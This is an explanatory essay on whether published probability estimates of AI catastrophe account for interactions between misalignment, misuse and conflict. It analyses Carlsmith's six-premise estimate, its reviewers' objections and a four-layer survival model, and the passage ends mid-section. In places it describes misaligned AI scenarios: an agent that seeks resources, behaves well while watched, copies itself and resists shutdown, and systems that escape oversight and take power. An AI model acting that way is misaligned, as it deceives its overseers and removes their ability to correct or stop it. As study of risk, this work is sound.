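# Whether published probability estimates of AI catastrophe account for interactions between routes

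## What it means for routes to interact, and three ways of reaching a total

Researchers, company leaders and forecasters publish estimates, informally called p(doom), of the probability that advanced artificial intelligence will cause a catastrophe, up to and including human extinction. These estimates vary widely. The highest in Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) is 99.99%, from the AI safety scientist Roman Yampolskiy. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, has said 10% to 25%, and the AI researcher Yann LeCun thinks doom is "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". Geoffrey Hinton, whose own estimate is 10% to 20%, told CNN that anybody who gives such an estimate is "really just making a wild guess".

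Most arguments about p(doom) are about how high it should be, but that depends on what the number includes. AI could lead to catastrophe by more than one route, and the routes can make each other more likely. For instance, a war could push a government into switching on a system that nobody has tested properly. A forecaster who estimates the risks from runaway AI and from war separately, then adds them, may count that case twice or overlook it.

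### Three routes and a mixed case

A route is a broad way in which AI could lead to catastrophe. There is no agreed list of routes. In *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, Chin (2025) reviewed the published lists, found that some have two categories and others six, and judged the choice of categories "fairly subjective". Three routes, misalignment, misuse and conflict, are enough to show the problem.

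Misalignment means that AI systems pursue aims their developers and users did not intend, in the worst case by taking power from humans. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues describe the elements of the following scenario in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023). A company under pressure from competitors gives an AI agent an ambitious goal and little supervision. Money, computing power and continued operation help with almost any goal, so the agent seeks them. It behaves well while people are watching and makes backup copies of itself. By the time its operators try to shut it down, they no longer can.

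Misuse means that people deliberately use AI to cause great harm or seize power, and the AI does what they ask. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) describes a scenario in which a small group gets control of an AI so capable that whoever controls it can overpower everyone else, and uses it to take over the world.

Conflict means war or destructive rivalry, between states or other groups, that AI causes, worsens or speeds up. Suppose two nuclear powers automate much of their early warning and response. One system misreads an exercise as an attack, the other side's system reacts, and officials who once had hours to check now have minutes. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, point out that automated systems, incomplete information and human pressure to respond can together start a war without any AI deciding to start one.

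In the mixed case, a state that is losing a war hands its logistics and targeting to a new AI system, although its engineers want another year to test it. The system turns out to have aims that nobody intended, and it uses its authority to take control for good. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, trace this path for civil, proxy and regional wars. They argue that time pressure favours hasty deployment, staff shortages favour handing decisions to machines, and the confusion of war makes a loss of control harder to notice. They call this the most speculative of the links they studied, and say it depends on how much speed and capability an army would gain by skipping safety work. It is still a useful test case, because it is hard to say which route it belongs to.

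### What the probability is a probability of

Combining routes requires a definition of the outcome they lead to, but people often give p(doom) without one. Some mean literal extinction. Others use the wider term "existential catastrophe", which means human extinction or another permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. This definition is still loose, and in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* the philosopher Hilary Greaves discusses four broad approaches to defining the term, only one of which is based on extinction. Sienicki and Sienicki use three endpoints (extinction, irreversible collapse of civilisation, and permanent loss of human influence over the future) and count an existential catastrophe if at least one occurs.

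The choice of endpoint can more than double an estimate. In 2023 Paul Christiano, who helped invent the standard method of training AI on human feedback, put the chance that most humans die within ten years of building powerful AI at 20%, and the chance that humanity has "somehow irreversibly messed up our future" within the same ten years at 46%. Both figures are in the collection *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. "Catastrophic" sets a lower bar than "existential", but definitions of it vary. Chin's starts at several million deaths. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) uses the word for disasters that affect roughly a tenth of the world's population.

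Estimates also differ in their deadlines. Commenters on the forum post *Stop talking about p(doom)* report that some people mean the next ten years, some mean this century (as the philosopher Toby Ord did in *The Precipice*), and at least one well-known podcaster means at any time in the future. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) includes an estimate that specifies both the outcome and the deadline. It reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety research team at Anthropic, puts the odds of human extinction within the next decade at over 10%. Adding that figure to one for disempowerment by 2100 would not give a meaningful total.

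The last term to define is a catastrophe "due to AI". In 2020 researchers surveyed 75 specialists in AI safety and governance about such existential catastrophes for *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*. Their definition included any existential catastrophe that humanity could have avoided by developing, deploying or governing AI differently. A reader pointed out that this would include a nuclear war that ended civilisation in 2050, even if nobody had built advanced AI by then, as long as a well-behaved AI would have prevented the war. The researchers replied that they had meant to include such cases, but acknowledged that they did not know whether respondents had read the question that way.

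### The arithmetic for two routes

Once the endpoint, deadline and causal test are fixed, the total is the probability that catastrophe happens by at least one route, or by several together. A route probability is the probability of catastrophe by one named route, averaged over everything that may happen on the others. A conditional probability is the probability of one thing given another, such as the chance of an AI takeover given that a major war has broken out.

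For two routes, A and B, the total follows from an identity in elementary probability:

P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B)

The subtraction is needed because the two terms before it each count anything that belongs to both A and B. The identity holds whether or not the routes influence each other.

In an example with illustrative numbers, there are 1,000 equally likely futures, 200 of them include a major war, and a catastrophe counts under every route that contributed to it.

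| Illustrative futures, out of 1,000 | Number | Misalignment? | Conflict? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misaligned AI takes over in peacetime | 40 | yes | no |
| Misaligned AI takes over with the help of a war | 40 | yes | yes |
| Weapons destroy civilisation in a war | 20 | no | yes |
| All catastrophes | 100 | 80 | 60 |

The route probability is 8% for misalignment and 6% for conflict. Adding them gives 14%, but only 100 of the 1,000 futures end in catastrophe, so the total is 10%. Subtracting the 4% of futures that fall under both routes, which were counted twice, corrects the sum.

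Because humanity can go extinct only once, P(A and B), here 4%, is almost always the chance of one extinction with two causes. Its size therefore depends on how the forecaster decides what counts as a cause.

### Overlap, amplification and hybrid catastrophes

People who say that AI risks "interact" can mean at least three different things, and a simple sum goes wrong differently on each.

Overlap means that some catastrophes count under more than one route, as the wartime takeovers in the table do. It is purely a matter of counting. Adding the routes counts these catastrophes twice, which makes the sum too high.

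Amplification is about causes in the world: a failure on one route makes catastrophe by another route more likely. In the illustrative futures, misaligned AI takes over in 40 of the 800 peaceful ones, or 5%, and in 40 of the 200 with a war, or 20%. War makes a takeover four times as likely. The route probability for misalignment averages over both conditions:

(0.8 × 5%) + (0.2 × 20%) = 8%

A forecaster who does this averaging has already included amplification and doesn't need to add anything for it. Another forecaster may picture an ordinary peaceful decade and put the chance of a takeover at 5%, then picture a war, think only of the weapons, and write down 2%. The sum is 7% when the total is 10%, because the estimates were too low, not because adding them was a mistake.

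Reducing the risk from one route can also increase the risk from another. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, argue that many current techniques for making AI do what its users want plausibly raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, since some users want terrible things. Two routes can become more or less likely together even if neither affects the other. Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish between failures that spread from one domain to the next and failures that share a cause. For example, if powerful AI becomes cheap everywhere, that may make both misuse and war more likely.

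A hybrid catastrophe needs failures on two or more routes together, none of which would have been enough alone. Suppose the mixed case differed in two ways: in peacetime the engineers would have had their year of testing and caught the problem, and without the AI the war would have ended in an armistice and a slow recovery. A forecaster who considers only misalignment concludes that testing will catch the problem, and one who considers only war concludes that people will rebuild. Both are correct about the route they consider, but neither estimate includes the catastrophe. In plain amplification the war multiplies a risk that already exists in peacetime, whereas in a pure hybrid the risk on each route alone is zero, so adding the separate risks gives a total of zero.

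The line between amplification and a hybrid is blurry, since a given wartime takeover might or might not have happened in peacetime. Overlap makes a summed estimate too high, while neglecting amplification and hybrids makes it too low. Kempkey and colleagues assess each path from war to catastrophe separately, without modelling how the paths affect each other. They write that this "cuts both ways", because paths that reinforce one another make their estimate too low, while paths with a common driver may be counted more than once. They do not say which error is larger.

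Grey and Segerie expect most real AI risks to combine several causes. They cite a review of over 1,600 documented AI risks, many of which do not fit cleanly into one category. The review is good evidence that the categories overlap, but weaker evidence about how catastrophes would actually happen, because it covers risks that people have described rather than a sample of disasters.

### Summing, conditioning, or asking once

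Forecasters get from routes to a figure in three ways.

The most obvious way to reach a total is to estimate the probability of each route and add the results. The sum is correct if three separate conditions hold: no catastrophe falls under two routes, every catastrophe falls under at least one, and each estimate is properly averaged over what might happen on the other routes. Sienicki and Sienicki, who decline to give a number, treat autonomous misalignment, misuse, organisational failure and competition as pathways that are neither mutually exclusive nor independent. They say that combining these pathways would require compatible definitions and an explicit treatment of overlap and dependence.

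The next way to reach a total is conditioning, which takes two forms. One is a chain of steps. The forecaster splits a scenario into steps, gives each a probability that assumes the earlier steps have happened, and multiplies the probabilities. Suppose there is a 50% chance that developers build a dangerous kind of system, a 20% chance that it then escapes control, and a 30% chance that nobody can then regain control. The total is 3%. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith used this method in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) and arrived at about 5%. A chain handles dependence between its own steps well, because each probability takes the earlier steps as given, but it leaves out every other scenario. Carlsmith says in a footnote that his 5% excludes scenarios that do not centre on misaligned AI seeking power, including those where AI puts the wrong humans in charge.

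In the other form of conditioning, the forecaster supposes that a catastrophe has happened and estimates what share of the probability belongs to each cause. On the forecasting site Metaculus, one question in the *Ragnarök Question Series* asks whether a global catastrophe, if one occurs, will be due to an AI failure. The 468 forecasters who answered put the chance at 25%. Turning this share into a probability of AI catastrophe means multiplying it by the chance of a global catastrophe, a separate forecast with its own problems. The shares can also overlap. In the illustrative table, misalignment contributed to 80 of the 100 catastrophes and conflict to 60, which makes 140% because the 40 wartime takeovers count under both. If the shares must add up to 100%, someone has to decide how to divide those 40 between the two causes.

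The last way is to ask for a single total without asking about routes. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, asked people attending a talk at Harvard for a single probability of extinction or severe disempowerment by AI. The question supposed "unimpeded" AI development, so these answers are also conditional, in this case on nobody slowing development. Logically, a single total includes every interaction. In the illustrative world, the right answer is 10% however anyone sorts the 100 catastrophes, and there is no overlap to subtract.

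A single percentage doesn't show whether the respondent considered interactions. Someone who carefully weighed wartime deployment and someone who pictured only a rogue AI in a data centre would each give one number. If a respondent wrote 6% because they forgot about wartime takeovers, readers would mistake them for an optimist.

### Where a mixed case goes

Every method that uses headings, whether by sums or by shares, needs an attribution rule to decide which cause a catastrophe counts under when several contributed. These rules usually appear in definitions and footnotes, and they can differ between studies that seem to be about the same thing.

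The 2020 survey had separate headings for war and misuse. The war heading covered catastrophes that came about through a war between humans, with AI as a necessary factor and deliberate human action, such as the use of weapons, as the immediate cause. The misuse heading covered intentional misuse outside such wars. *Overview and analysis of transformative AI misuse*, published by the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group, instead treats people using obedient AI to wage a war of extinction as one of the leading examples of misuse. The same war can therefore count as war in one study and misuse in the other, so the two misuse figures measure different things.

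The survey's categories handle the wartime takeover less well. It does not fit the war heading, since the immediate cause is the AI system and not people with weapons. It would most likely be counted under the AI takeover scenarios or "other", which keeps its probability in the total but hides the role of the war. In the illustrative table, that rule gives misalignment 8% and conflict 2%, which add up to the correct 10%. But it makes conflict look like a minor worry, even though war contributed to 60 of the 100 catastrophes. Under a stricter pair of rules, where misalignment covers only peacetime and conflict covers only weapons, the case is not counted at all and the sum is 6%. The survey lists the mutual exclusivity of its scenarios among its limitations.

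Interpreting any published figure therefore requires knowing which routes it includes, how the forecaster combined them, and where a case like the wartime takeover fits. Carlsmith's 5% covers one route, and he calculated it by multiplying the conditional probabilities of a series of steps. A takeover by a badly tested military system belongs inside that estimate because it centres on misaligned AI seeking power, but how much weight it has there depends on whether Carlsmith had wars in mind when judging how likely people are to deploy a dangerous system.

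## Carlsmith's six-premise estimate and what its reviewers said was missing

Carlsmith released *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* in April 2021, while working at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy. His estimate is a premise decomposition, a chain in which each step's probability assumes the earlier steps hold. The argument concerns what he calls APS (advanced, planning and strategically aware) systems. Such a system outperforms the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, like scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. It makes plans in pursuit of objectives, and it understands the world well enough to predict how gaining power over people would affect those plans.

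Everything in the argument has to happen by 2070.

| Premise | What has to be true | Probability, given the premises above | Running product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines | Building APS systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| Incentives | There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Alignment difficulty | Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
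| High-impact failures | Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| Disempowerment | This power-seeking grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| Catastrophe | That loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Three of the premises (alignment difficulty, high-impact failures and disempowerment) together cut the estimate by a factor of about ten. On alignment difficulty, Carlsmith expects it to be very hard to build a system that would never seek power, but he is much less sure how hard it is to build one that doesn't seek power in the circumstances it actually meets. He doubts the high-impact failures premise largely because of "warning shots", smaller failures that alert people to a problem while they can still fix it. On disempowerment, he points out that a trillion dollars of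 damage, about six Hurricane Katrinas, is far less than the end of human control.

Carlsmith's 65% for timelines was a 2021 forecast, and he invites readers to substitute their own number. A reader who now treats that premise as certain and keeps his other estimates gets about 8%.

Carlsmith has raised his own estimate too, adding a note in May 2022 that it was now above 10%. The note gives no new figures for the premises, so readers can't tell which of them changed. If only disempowerment changed, its probability would have had to rise from 40% to about 78%. In a reply included in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, by Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Carlsmith had said he was thinking about raising that probability because the futures in which AI does a trillion dollars of damage and the futures in which it takes over might overlap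 more than he had assumed.

Carlsmith gave a vaguer figure in November 2025, when he wrote in a post about leaving Open Philanthropy for Anthropic that the technology AI companies are building has a "double-digit" probability of destroying humanity's entire future. He didn't specify a deadline or a route, so this might be a higher estimate of the same risk, or much the same estimate with misuse, war and the years after 2070 added.

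### What each premise takes as given

Written out in full, the calculation is:

P(1) × P(2 | 1) × P(3 | 1, 2) × P(4 | 1–3) × P(5 | 1–4) × P(6 | 1–5)

The vertical bar means "given". The conditions to the right of each bar are all earlier premises of the same argument about power-seeking AI, and they don't include wars, coups or engineered pandemics.

The calculation is still valid, however strongly wars affect the outcome, as long as each probability averages over futures with and without a war. For high-impact failures, suppose (the numbers are illustrative) that a major war breaks out in 20% of the futures where the first three premises hold, and that the chance of a high-impact failure is 60% without a war and 85% with one:

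(0.8 × 60%) + (0.2 × 85%) = 65%

That happens to be Carlsmith's number, and in this example the effect of war is already inside it.

The averaging is harder for later premises. In the illustrative futures, failures are more common in wartime, so the share of futures with a war rises from 20% to 26% by the disempowerment premise. A forecaster estimating that premise should assume war is more likely, but could easily fail to. Carlsmith warns more generally that people may struggle to imagine that the earlier premises have really come true, and so treat the premises as less correlated than they are.

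War can also lower the estimate. Carlsmith expects that people will eventually be able to build agents that match or exceed human abilities, "absent catastrophe" or some other disruption of science. A war that wrecked the world's chip factories would make the timelines premise less likely, and a war that ended civilisation would rule out any later AI takeover. A sound estimate of 65% for the timelines premise takes those futures into account.

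### Where rivalry enters the premises

Carlsmith's numbers don't show whether he did this averaging, but his report contains a fair amount of evidence on the question, mostly in the chapter on why anyone would deploy a system that might turn on them.

Competition is a large part of Carlsmith's answer. Making a system safe takes time that a developer could spend making it more capable, so a developer who fears falling behind may accept more risk. That pushes competitors to accept more risk too, which pushes the first developer further. Carlsmith does not think this has to happen. He notes that pharmaceutical companies also compete to be first, but regulation, liability and market pressure seem to have prevented a race to the bottom on safety.

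The number of competitors is a separate risk factor. Once some developers can build APS systems, more and more others will be able to, and the more there are, the more likely one of them is to be overconfident or reckless. If the reckless ones also improve their systems faster because they spend less on safety, the least careful people could end up with the most powerful AI. Carlsmith compares the temptation to use these systems to having a laboratory of genetically engineered chimpanzees that are cleverer than humans. The chimpanzees could design vaccines, win elections for whoever used them, or help an army dominate its rivals, and people who refused to use them would lose to those who did.

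Carlsmith returns to these arguments when he assigns the probabilities. Under alignment difficulty, he lists "dysfunctional competitive dynamics" among the reasons people might knowingly deploy a system that could be misaligned. Under high-impact failures, he is pessimistic about international coordination and expects the less responsible developers to go ahead and pressure the others to follow. The disempowerment premise covers the combined effect of many systems, whether or not they work together. He describes a misaligned system that behaves well for years after deployment, until other misaligned systems have disrupted civilisation so badly that the first system has more to gain from seeking power than from cooperating.

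If Carlsmith's probabilities average over futures with and without conflict, his 5% estimate already includes any increase in misalignment risk from conflict. The evidence that it does is good for commercial or geopolitical competition, which he discusses at length and cites as a reason for specific probabilities. The evidence is weaker for war. He mentions military conflict as a case where some people may knowingly risk their own death or disempowerment, but he doesn't estimate how likely a war is or how much it would raise the risk.

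Misaligned AI can also affect the other routes. Carlsmith's list of ways an AI could gain power includes spreading conflict and mistrust to weaken human institutions, and backing dictators or terrorists. His 5% covers these cases if the AI ends up in control.

A misaligned AI system could lead to an existential catastrophe without ending up in control. Suppose it does a trillion dollars of damage by tampering with a country's power grid and banks, the government blames a nuclear-armed rival, and the two sides destroy each other. Carlsmith's first four premises are then true, but the disempowerment premise is false because no AI has taken power from anyone. His numbers imply about an 8% chance of a high-impact failure that does not disempower humanity. His 5% estimate excludes any existential catastrophe that such a failure might cause through war or misuse.

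### What Carlsmith says the figure leaves out

Carlsmith calls his result a lower bound, even for catastrophes from power-seeking AI before 2070, because such a catastrophe could happen with one of the premises false. Someone might accidentally deploy a dangerous system that did not look attractive to deploy. Researchers might build one out of curiosity, without strong incentives. A system that does not meet his definition of APS might seek power anyway. He would add "maybe" a percentage point or two for these cases, which raises the estimate to 6% or 7%.

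That allowance doesn't cover the scenarios he excludes on purpose. He leaves out those where AI empowers the wrong people and those where misaligned AI causes an existential catastrophe without seeking power. The 5% is therefore a lower bound on both the risk from misalignment and the total risk from AI, and it falls short of the total by a wider, unknown margin. An early reader asked Carlsmith for his estimate of all existential risk from AI, pointing out that a narrow definition of "misaligned AI" can make a risk look small by moving part of it into another category.

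Carlsmith's 5% is a rough estimate. When he tried low and high values for every premise, the results ran from about 0.1% to about 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and which considerations he had in mind that day. He also tried drawing the value for each premise at random from a range. This narrowed the spread, but he says it missed certain correlations. For instance, someone who is too optimistic about how easily engineers can align AI is probably also too optimistic about how often deployed systems fail, and a model that draws the two values separately will miss that. These correlations are between steps on one route, so accounting for them would not show how routes interact, such as whether a war makes the whole sequence more likely.

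### The reviewers

Open Philanthropy collected reviews of the report, and Carlsmith published a table of 12 reviewers' probabilities and main objections. Their probabilities of catastrophe by 2070 range from 0.00002%, from the philosopher David Thorstad, to more than 77%, from Soares. Half of the reviewers gave 2% or less. Open Philanthropy later paid for reviews by 21 superforecasters, generalists whose short-range forecasts have scored well for accuracy.

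The table below compares Carlsmith and the superforecasters with three of the 12 reviewers: Leopold Aschenbrenner, who expected a longer wait for APS systems and thought people could correct failures fairly easily, and the forecasters Eli Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo, who were both more worried than Carlsmith. The "product" column multiplies the premise probabilities in each row. The last column is the overall probability the reviewers gave, which they could set without multiplying anything.

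| | Timelines | Incentives | Alignment difficulty | High-impact failures | Disempowerment | Catastrophe | Product | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith | 65% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 40% | 95% | 5% | 5% |
| Aschenbrenner | 25% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 20% | 50% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Lifland | 65% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 80% | 95% | 30% | 30% |
| Kokotajlo | 77% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 98% | 44% | 65% |
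| Superforecasters (medians) | 80% | 90% | 58% | 25% | 5% | 40% | 0.2% | 1% |

Most of the objections concern the premises: how soon the systems will arrive, whether they will have goals in any worrying sense, and whether people will react to warning shots. Only one of the 12 reviewers, an anonymous academic computer scientist, objected that the framing neglects correlations between catastrophe from human misuse and catastrophe from misaligned AI.

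How that objection affects the estimate depends on why the two risks are correlated. If misuse makes misaligned power-seeking more likely, for example because terrorists release a system that its developers had kept under guard, then the premises should average over misuse, just as they should over war. If the two only share a cause, such as careless governments, Carlsmith's 5% can be right. But it would be a mistake to add the 5% to a separate estimate for misuse, because that assumes the two kinds of catastrophe never coincide.

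The same reviewer suggested that human misuse might also lower the risk by providing warning shots that prompt corrections. For example, an AI-assisted attack that killed thousands of people could frighten governments into controls that also catch misaligned systems. The reviewer evidently thought these interactions mattered, but still put the overall probability below 0.001%, far below Carlsmith's 5% and one of the lowest in the table. Carlsmith noted, however, that the reviewer may have misread the last premise.

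### Lifland's second number

Lifland gave a probability of 30% for the six-premise catastrophe and, in the same answer, about 35% to 40% for any existential catastrophe caused by AI. He therefore thought the premises left out about 5 to 10 percentage points of risk.

The six-premise catastrophe does not happen in 70% of futures. The remaining 5 to 10 percentage points of risk must all fall within that 70%, so the chance of some other AI catastrophe, given that this kind doesn't happen, is between 5/70 and 10/70, or roughly 7% to 14%. Misuse and conflict account for only part of that probability, because it also includes misalignment cases that Lifland thought the premises missed, such as the deployment of systems that do not look attractive to deploy.

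The 7% to 14% equals the route probability for misuse and conflict only if those routes are independent of power-seeking AI. Suppose, as an illustration, that misuse or war contributes to half of Lifland's power-seeking catastrophes and to all the catastrophes outside that route. Then misuse and war play a part in 15% of futures through the overlap and in another 5% to 10% on their own, for a route probability of 20% to 25%. Adding this to the 30% for power-seeking AI would give 50% to 55%, far above the total he stated. Lifland avoided this problem by giving a total alongside the figure for one route, although he did not say how he arrived at the total.

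He left a fairly small share of his total for everything else, between a seventh and a quarter. *Non-loss of control AGI-related catastrophes are out of control too*, an entry in an Open Philanthropy essay contest, leaves half. It puts the probability of loss of control at about 6% and the probability of any catastrophe related to artificial general intelligence at about 12%, assuming that someone builds it by 2070.

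### Whether multiplying makes the answer too low

Several reviewers had a more basic complaint, that multiplying the probabilities of many premises gives a low answer almost regardless of the subject. People call this the multiple-stage fallacy. Soares argues that someone who wants to seem reasonably uncertain will put each step near 50%, so an argument with n steps comes out near 1 in 2ⁿ, which is 12.5% for three steps and about 1.5% for six. Carlsmith's 5% lies between the two, and Soares worries that it mostly reflects the number of premises.

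His remedy is to let the later probabilities become extreme, because if the first few steps of a prediction come true, that is evidence of some underlying force that will probably make the rest come true. He admits to falling short of this. He got 77% with a three-premise version of the argument and 69% with six premises and quick guesses.

Other evidence points the same way but is inconclusive. The superforecasters' medians for the individual premises multiply to 0.2%, a fifth of the 1% they gave for the whole argument. Part of that gap may arise because the median of a set of products need not equal the product of the medians. Kokotajlo, who shared the worry about multiple stages, gave an overall figure 21 percentage points above the product of his premise probabilities. Carlsmith, however, still got about 5% when he rewrote his argument with three premises. That result is weaker evidence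 than it would otherwise be, because he was already used to the six-premise version and tried to keep his numbers consistent.

Carlsmith's main reply in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* is that short arguments have the opposite fault. Reducing a claim to one or two premises, or forecasting the conclusion directly, can hide how many things have to go right for it to be true. He gave Soares the example of predicting that next New Year's Day you will be struck by lightning while a shark is eating you, shortly after you win the lottery. Anyone who doesn't consider the parts of that prediction separately will overestimate its probability. The number of premises should match the number of steps an argument really has. Carlsmith thinks three is close to the minimum for the AI risk argument: AI arrives, alignment turns out to be a real problem, and people fail to solve it.

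Carlsmith accepted that a common factor might make the premises true or false together, and suggested "general civilizational incompetence". Soares had cited the response to the coronavirus, calling the pandemic a 10 trillion dollar warning shot that the world was about to waste. Carlsmith replied that Chernobyl and Three Mile Island were much smaller disasters but brought a strong reaction. If incompetence is the common factor, a world that ignores warnings about misaligned AI is probably also bad at preventing wars and keeping dangerous tools away from terrorists. Correcting the multiple-stage problem would then raise both the estimate for misalignment and its overlap with the other routes, so the total probability of catastrophe would rise by less than the sum of the routes' probabilities would.

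Soares also objected that Carlsmith's argument makes catastrophe depend on six things all being true, so that humanity survives if any one of them is false. Soares thinks survival is the outcome that needs many things to go right. In his example, which uses made-up numbers, humanity must have at least 20 years to prepare (50% likely), a fairly easy alignment problem (75%) and a competent research culture (60%). Multiplying these gives a 22.5% chance of survival, though none of the three probabilities is especially pessimistic. Carlsmith found the example helpful but doubted that survival requires all three conditions, since humanity might survive with less than 20 years to prepare, or a mediocre research community might solve an easy version of the problem.

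Lifland wanted to change the starting point for a similar reason. He compared the problem to a strategy board game, where good players work towards positions from which they expect to win. For AI, that would be a position where nobody is going to deploy a system that disempowers humanity. He argued that Carlsmith's premises lead people to picture one system or group of systems, and to forget that if it turns out harmless, somebody else will build another. Carlsmith agreed that the chance of reaching a position where nobody deploys such a system matters, and that his report could perhaps have put more emphasis on humanity's need to reach one. But he replied that estimating the chance of a good future would also mean estimating how likely people are to misuse AI that does what they ask, as well as risks unrelated to AI, which he had left outside the scope of his report.

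## Decompositions that cover survival or several routes

A forecaster can also start from the ways humanity might survive. *AI Survival Stories* (2025), by the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, describes four ways a two-step argument for doom could fail. The argument is that AI will become extremely powerful, and that extremely powerful AI will destroy humanity. In a technical plateau, the science is too hard for anyone to build such systems. In a cultural plateau, humanity bans the research. In an alignment story, powerful AI arrives but its goals give it no reason to destroy humanity. In an oversight story, it does have such a reason, but people reliably detect and disable the systems that would act on it.

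Cappelen and his co-authors picture these as four slices of Swiss cheese. Each slice has holes, and humanity is lost only if something gets through all four. Failing to survive includes extinction, a drastic fall in population lasting thousands of years, and the loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices. It excludes a world in which AI governs but leaves people a good deal of freedom in their own lives. The results cover a few thousand years, so they are not comparable with Carlsmith's estimate for 2070.

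### Four layers, multiplied

With T, C, A and O for the technical plateau, cultural plateau, alignment and oversight, the formula is:

P(doom) = P(T fails) × P(C fails | T fails) × P(A fails | T and C fail) × P(O fails | T, C and A fail)

Cappelen and colleagues compare this to tossing up to four weighted coins, stopping at the first heads, which means humanity survives. Their calculation starts from survival, but it is the same kind of chain as Carlsmith's, with four steps instead of six. In both chains, one piece of good luck at any step saves everyone, which is the feature Soares objected to.

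The paper applies the formula to several imaginary forecasters. The middle columns of the table give the chance that each layer works if the earlier ones have failed.

| Imaginary forecaster | Technical plateau | Cultural plateau | Alignment | Oversight | Doom |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| Alignment fan | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
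| Cultural plateau fan | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |

Another case is a "hesitant pessimist", who gives each layer between 5% and 25%. The paper reports the resulting range as 24% to 81%, but the lower figure should be about 32% (0.75 to the fourth power).

These numbers are examples, and they mostly show how fast disagreements compound. The pessimist and the strong optimist differ by a factor of nine on each layer, and so by a factor of 6,561 on the probability of doom. Cappelen and colleagues themselves claim only that the risk is significant, "say at least 5%". If someone gives the two plateaus a combined 80% chance, that leaves a 20% chance of extremely powerful AI, and keeping the probability of doom below 5% then requires at least 75% confidence that alignment or oversight will work.

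How convincing this is depends on the obstacles they describe for each layer. AI is attracting a lot of money and talent, which counts against a technical plateau. A ban needs worldwide agreement, even though each country and company would gain by continuing to develop AI. Scarce resources and human attempts to stay in control give AI reasons to come into conflict with people. Oversight has to work almost perfectly for thousands of years, even though people and off switches are fallible. That last argument depends heavily on the long horizon, and someone who cares about the next 50 years can reasonably be more hopeful about oversight.

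### When a war weakens several layers

Cappelen and colleagues say that survival depends partly on whether the holes in each layer are independent of the holes in the other layers. They describe the challenges to the four stories as "structurally independent", but later concede that the challenges to alignment and oversight overlap. Fallible human bottlenecks threaten both, and an AI in conflict with humanity would be harder to align and control.

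The formula can account for interactions between routes, as any chain of conditional probabilities can. However, the examples don't show how much the conditioning changed the estimates. The moderate optimist gives oversight a 50% chance of working after everything else has failed, but the example gives no estimate for oversight on its own to compare it with.

War is a good test case because it could damage three layers at once. Countries at war are unlikely to agree on a ban, and each has reasons to rush alignment and skimp on oversight. In this illustration, a major war has a 20% chance of breaking out during the critical years. The technical plateau has a 50% chance of failing either way, because war doesn't change how hard the science is. Each of the other three layers has a 50% chance of failing in peace and an 80% chance in war.

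| Illustrative calculation | Ban fails | Alignment fails | Oversight fails | Doom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peace only | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.3% |
| War only | 80% | 80% | 80% | 25.6% |
| Each layer averaged over war and peace, then multiplied | 56% | 56% | 56% | 8.8% |
| Each layer conditional on the earlier failures | 56% | 58.6% | 61.7% | 10.1% |

The correct probability of doom is 10.1%. A forecaster who assumes peace gets 6.3%. One who allows for war but averages each layer separately gets 8.8%, which is still too low because, as with Carlsmith's later premises, the share of futures with a war rises at each step. That share is 39% once a ban and alignment have both failed, and about half among the futures that end in doom.

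War is a fairly mild common cause in this example. If the four layers each failed half the time and always failed together, the chance of doom would be 50%, eight times the moderate optimist's figure. Dung and Mai (2025) give a more extreme example in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*. Ten safety techniques that each fail 10% of the time will all fail together once in 10 billion cases if their failures are independent, and once in ten if they are perfectly correlated.

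Dung and Mai then compared seven alignment techniques against seven conditions that might make them fail, and tentatively concluded that many of the conditions apply to more than one technique. One is an unwillingness to accept the "safety tax", meaning the money, time or performance that a developer gives up to make a system safe. A country at war might well be unwilling to accept it. Their analysis is theoretical and covers techniques for training and designing AI, so it concerns holes within the alignment layer more than holes that run through all four layers. It still suggests that independence between the layers is a poor default assumption.

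Layers can also interfere with each other. Cappelen and colleagues imagine a safety system that stops an AI from destroying a small city in 2030. Because the disaster is averted, people aren't frightened enough to ban AI development, and in 2040 a stronger AI gets past the same safety system and destroys humanity.

### Misuse is half inside the model, and war is mostly outside

Cappelen and colleagues name terrorist misuse and rogue AI as two of the most salient ways that extremely powerful AI could end humanity. They define the technical plateau as ruling out both, so the first layer of their model includes misuse.

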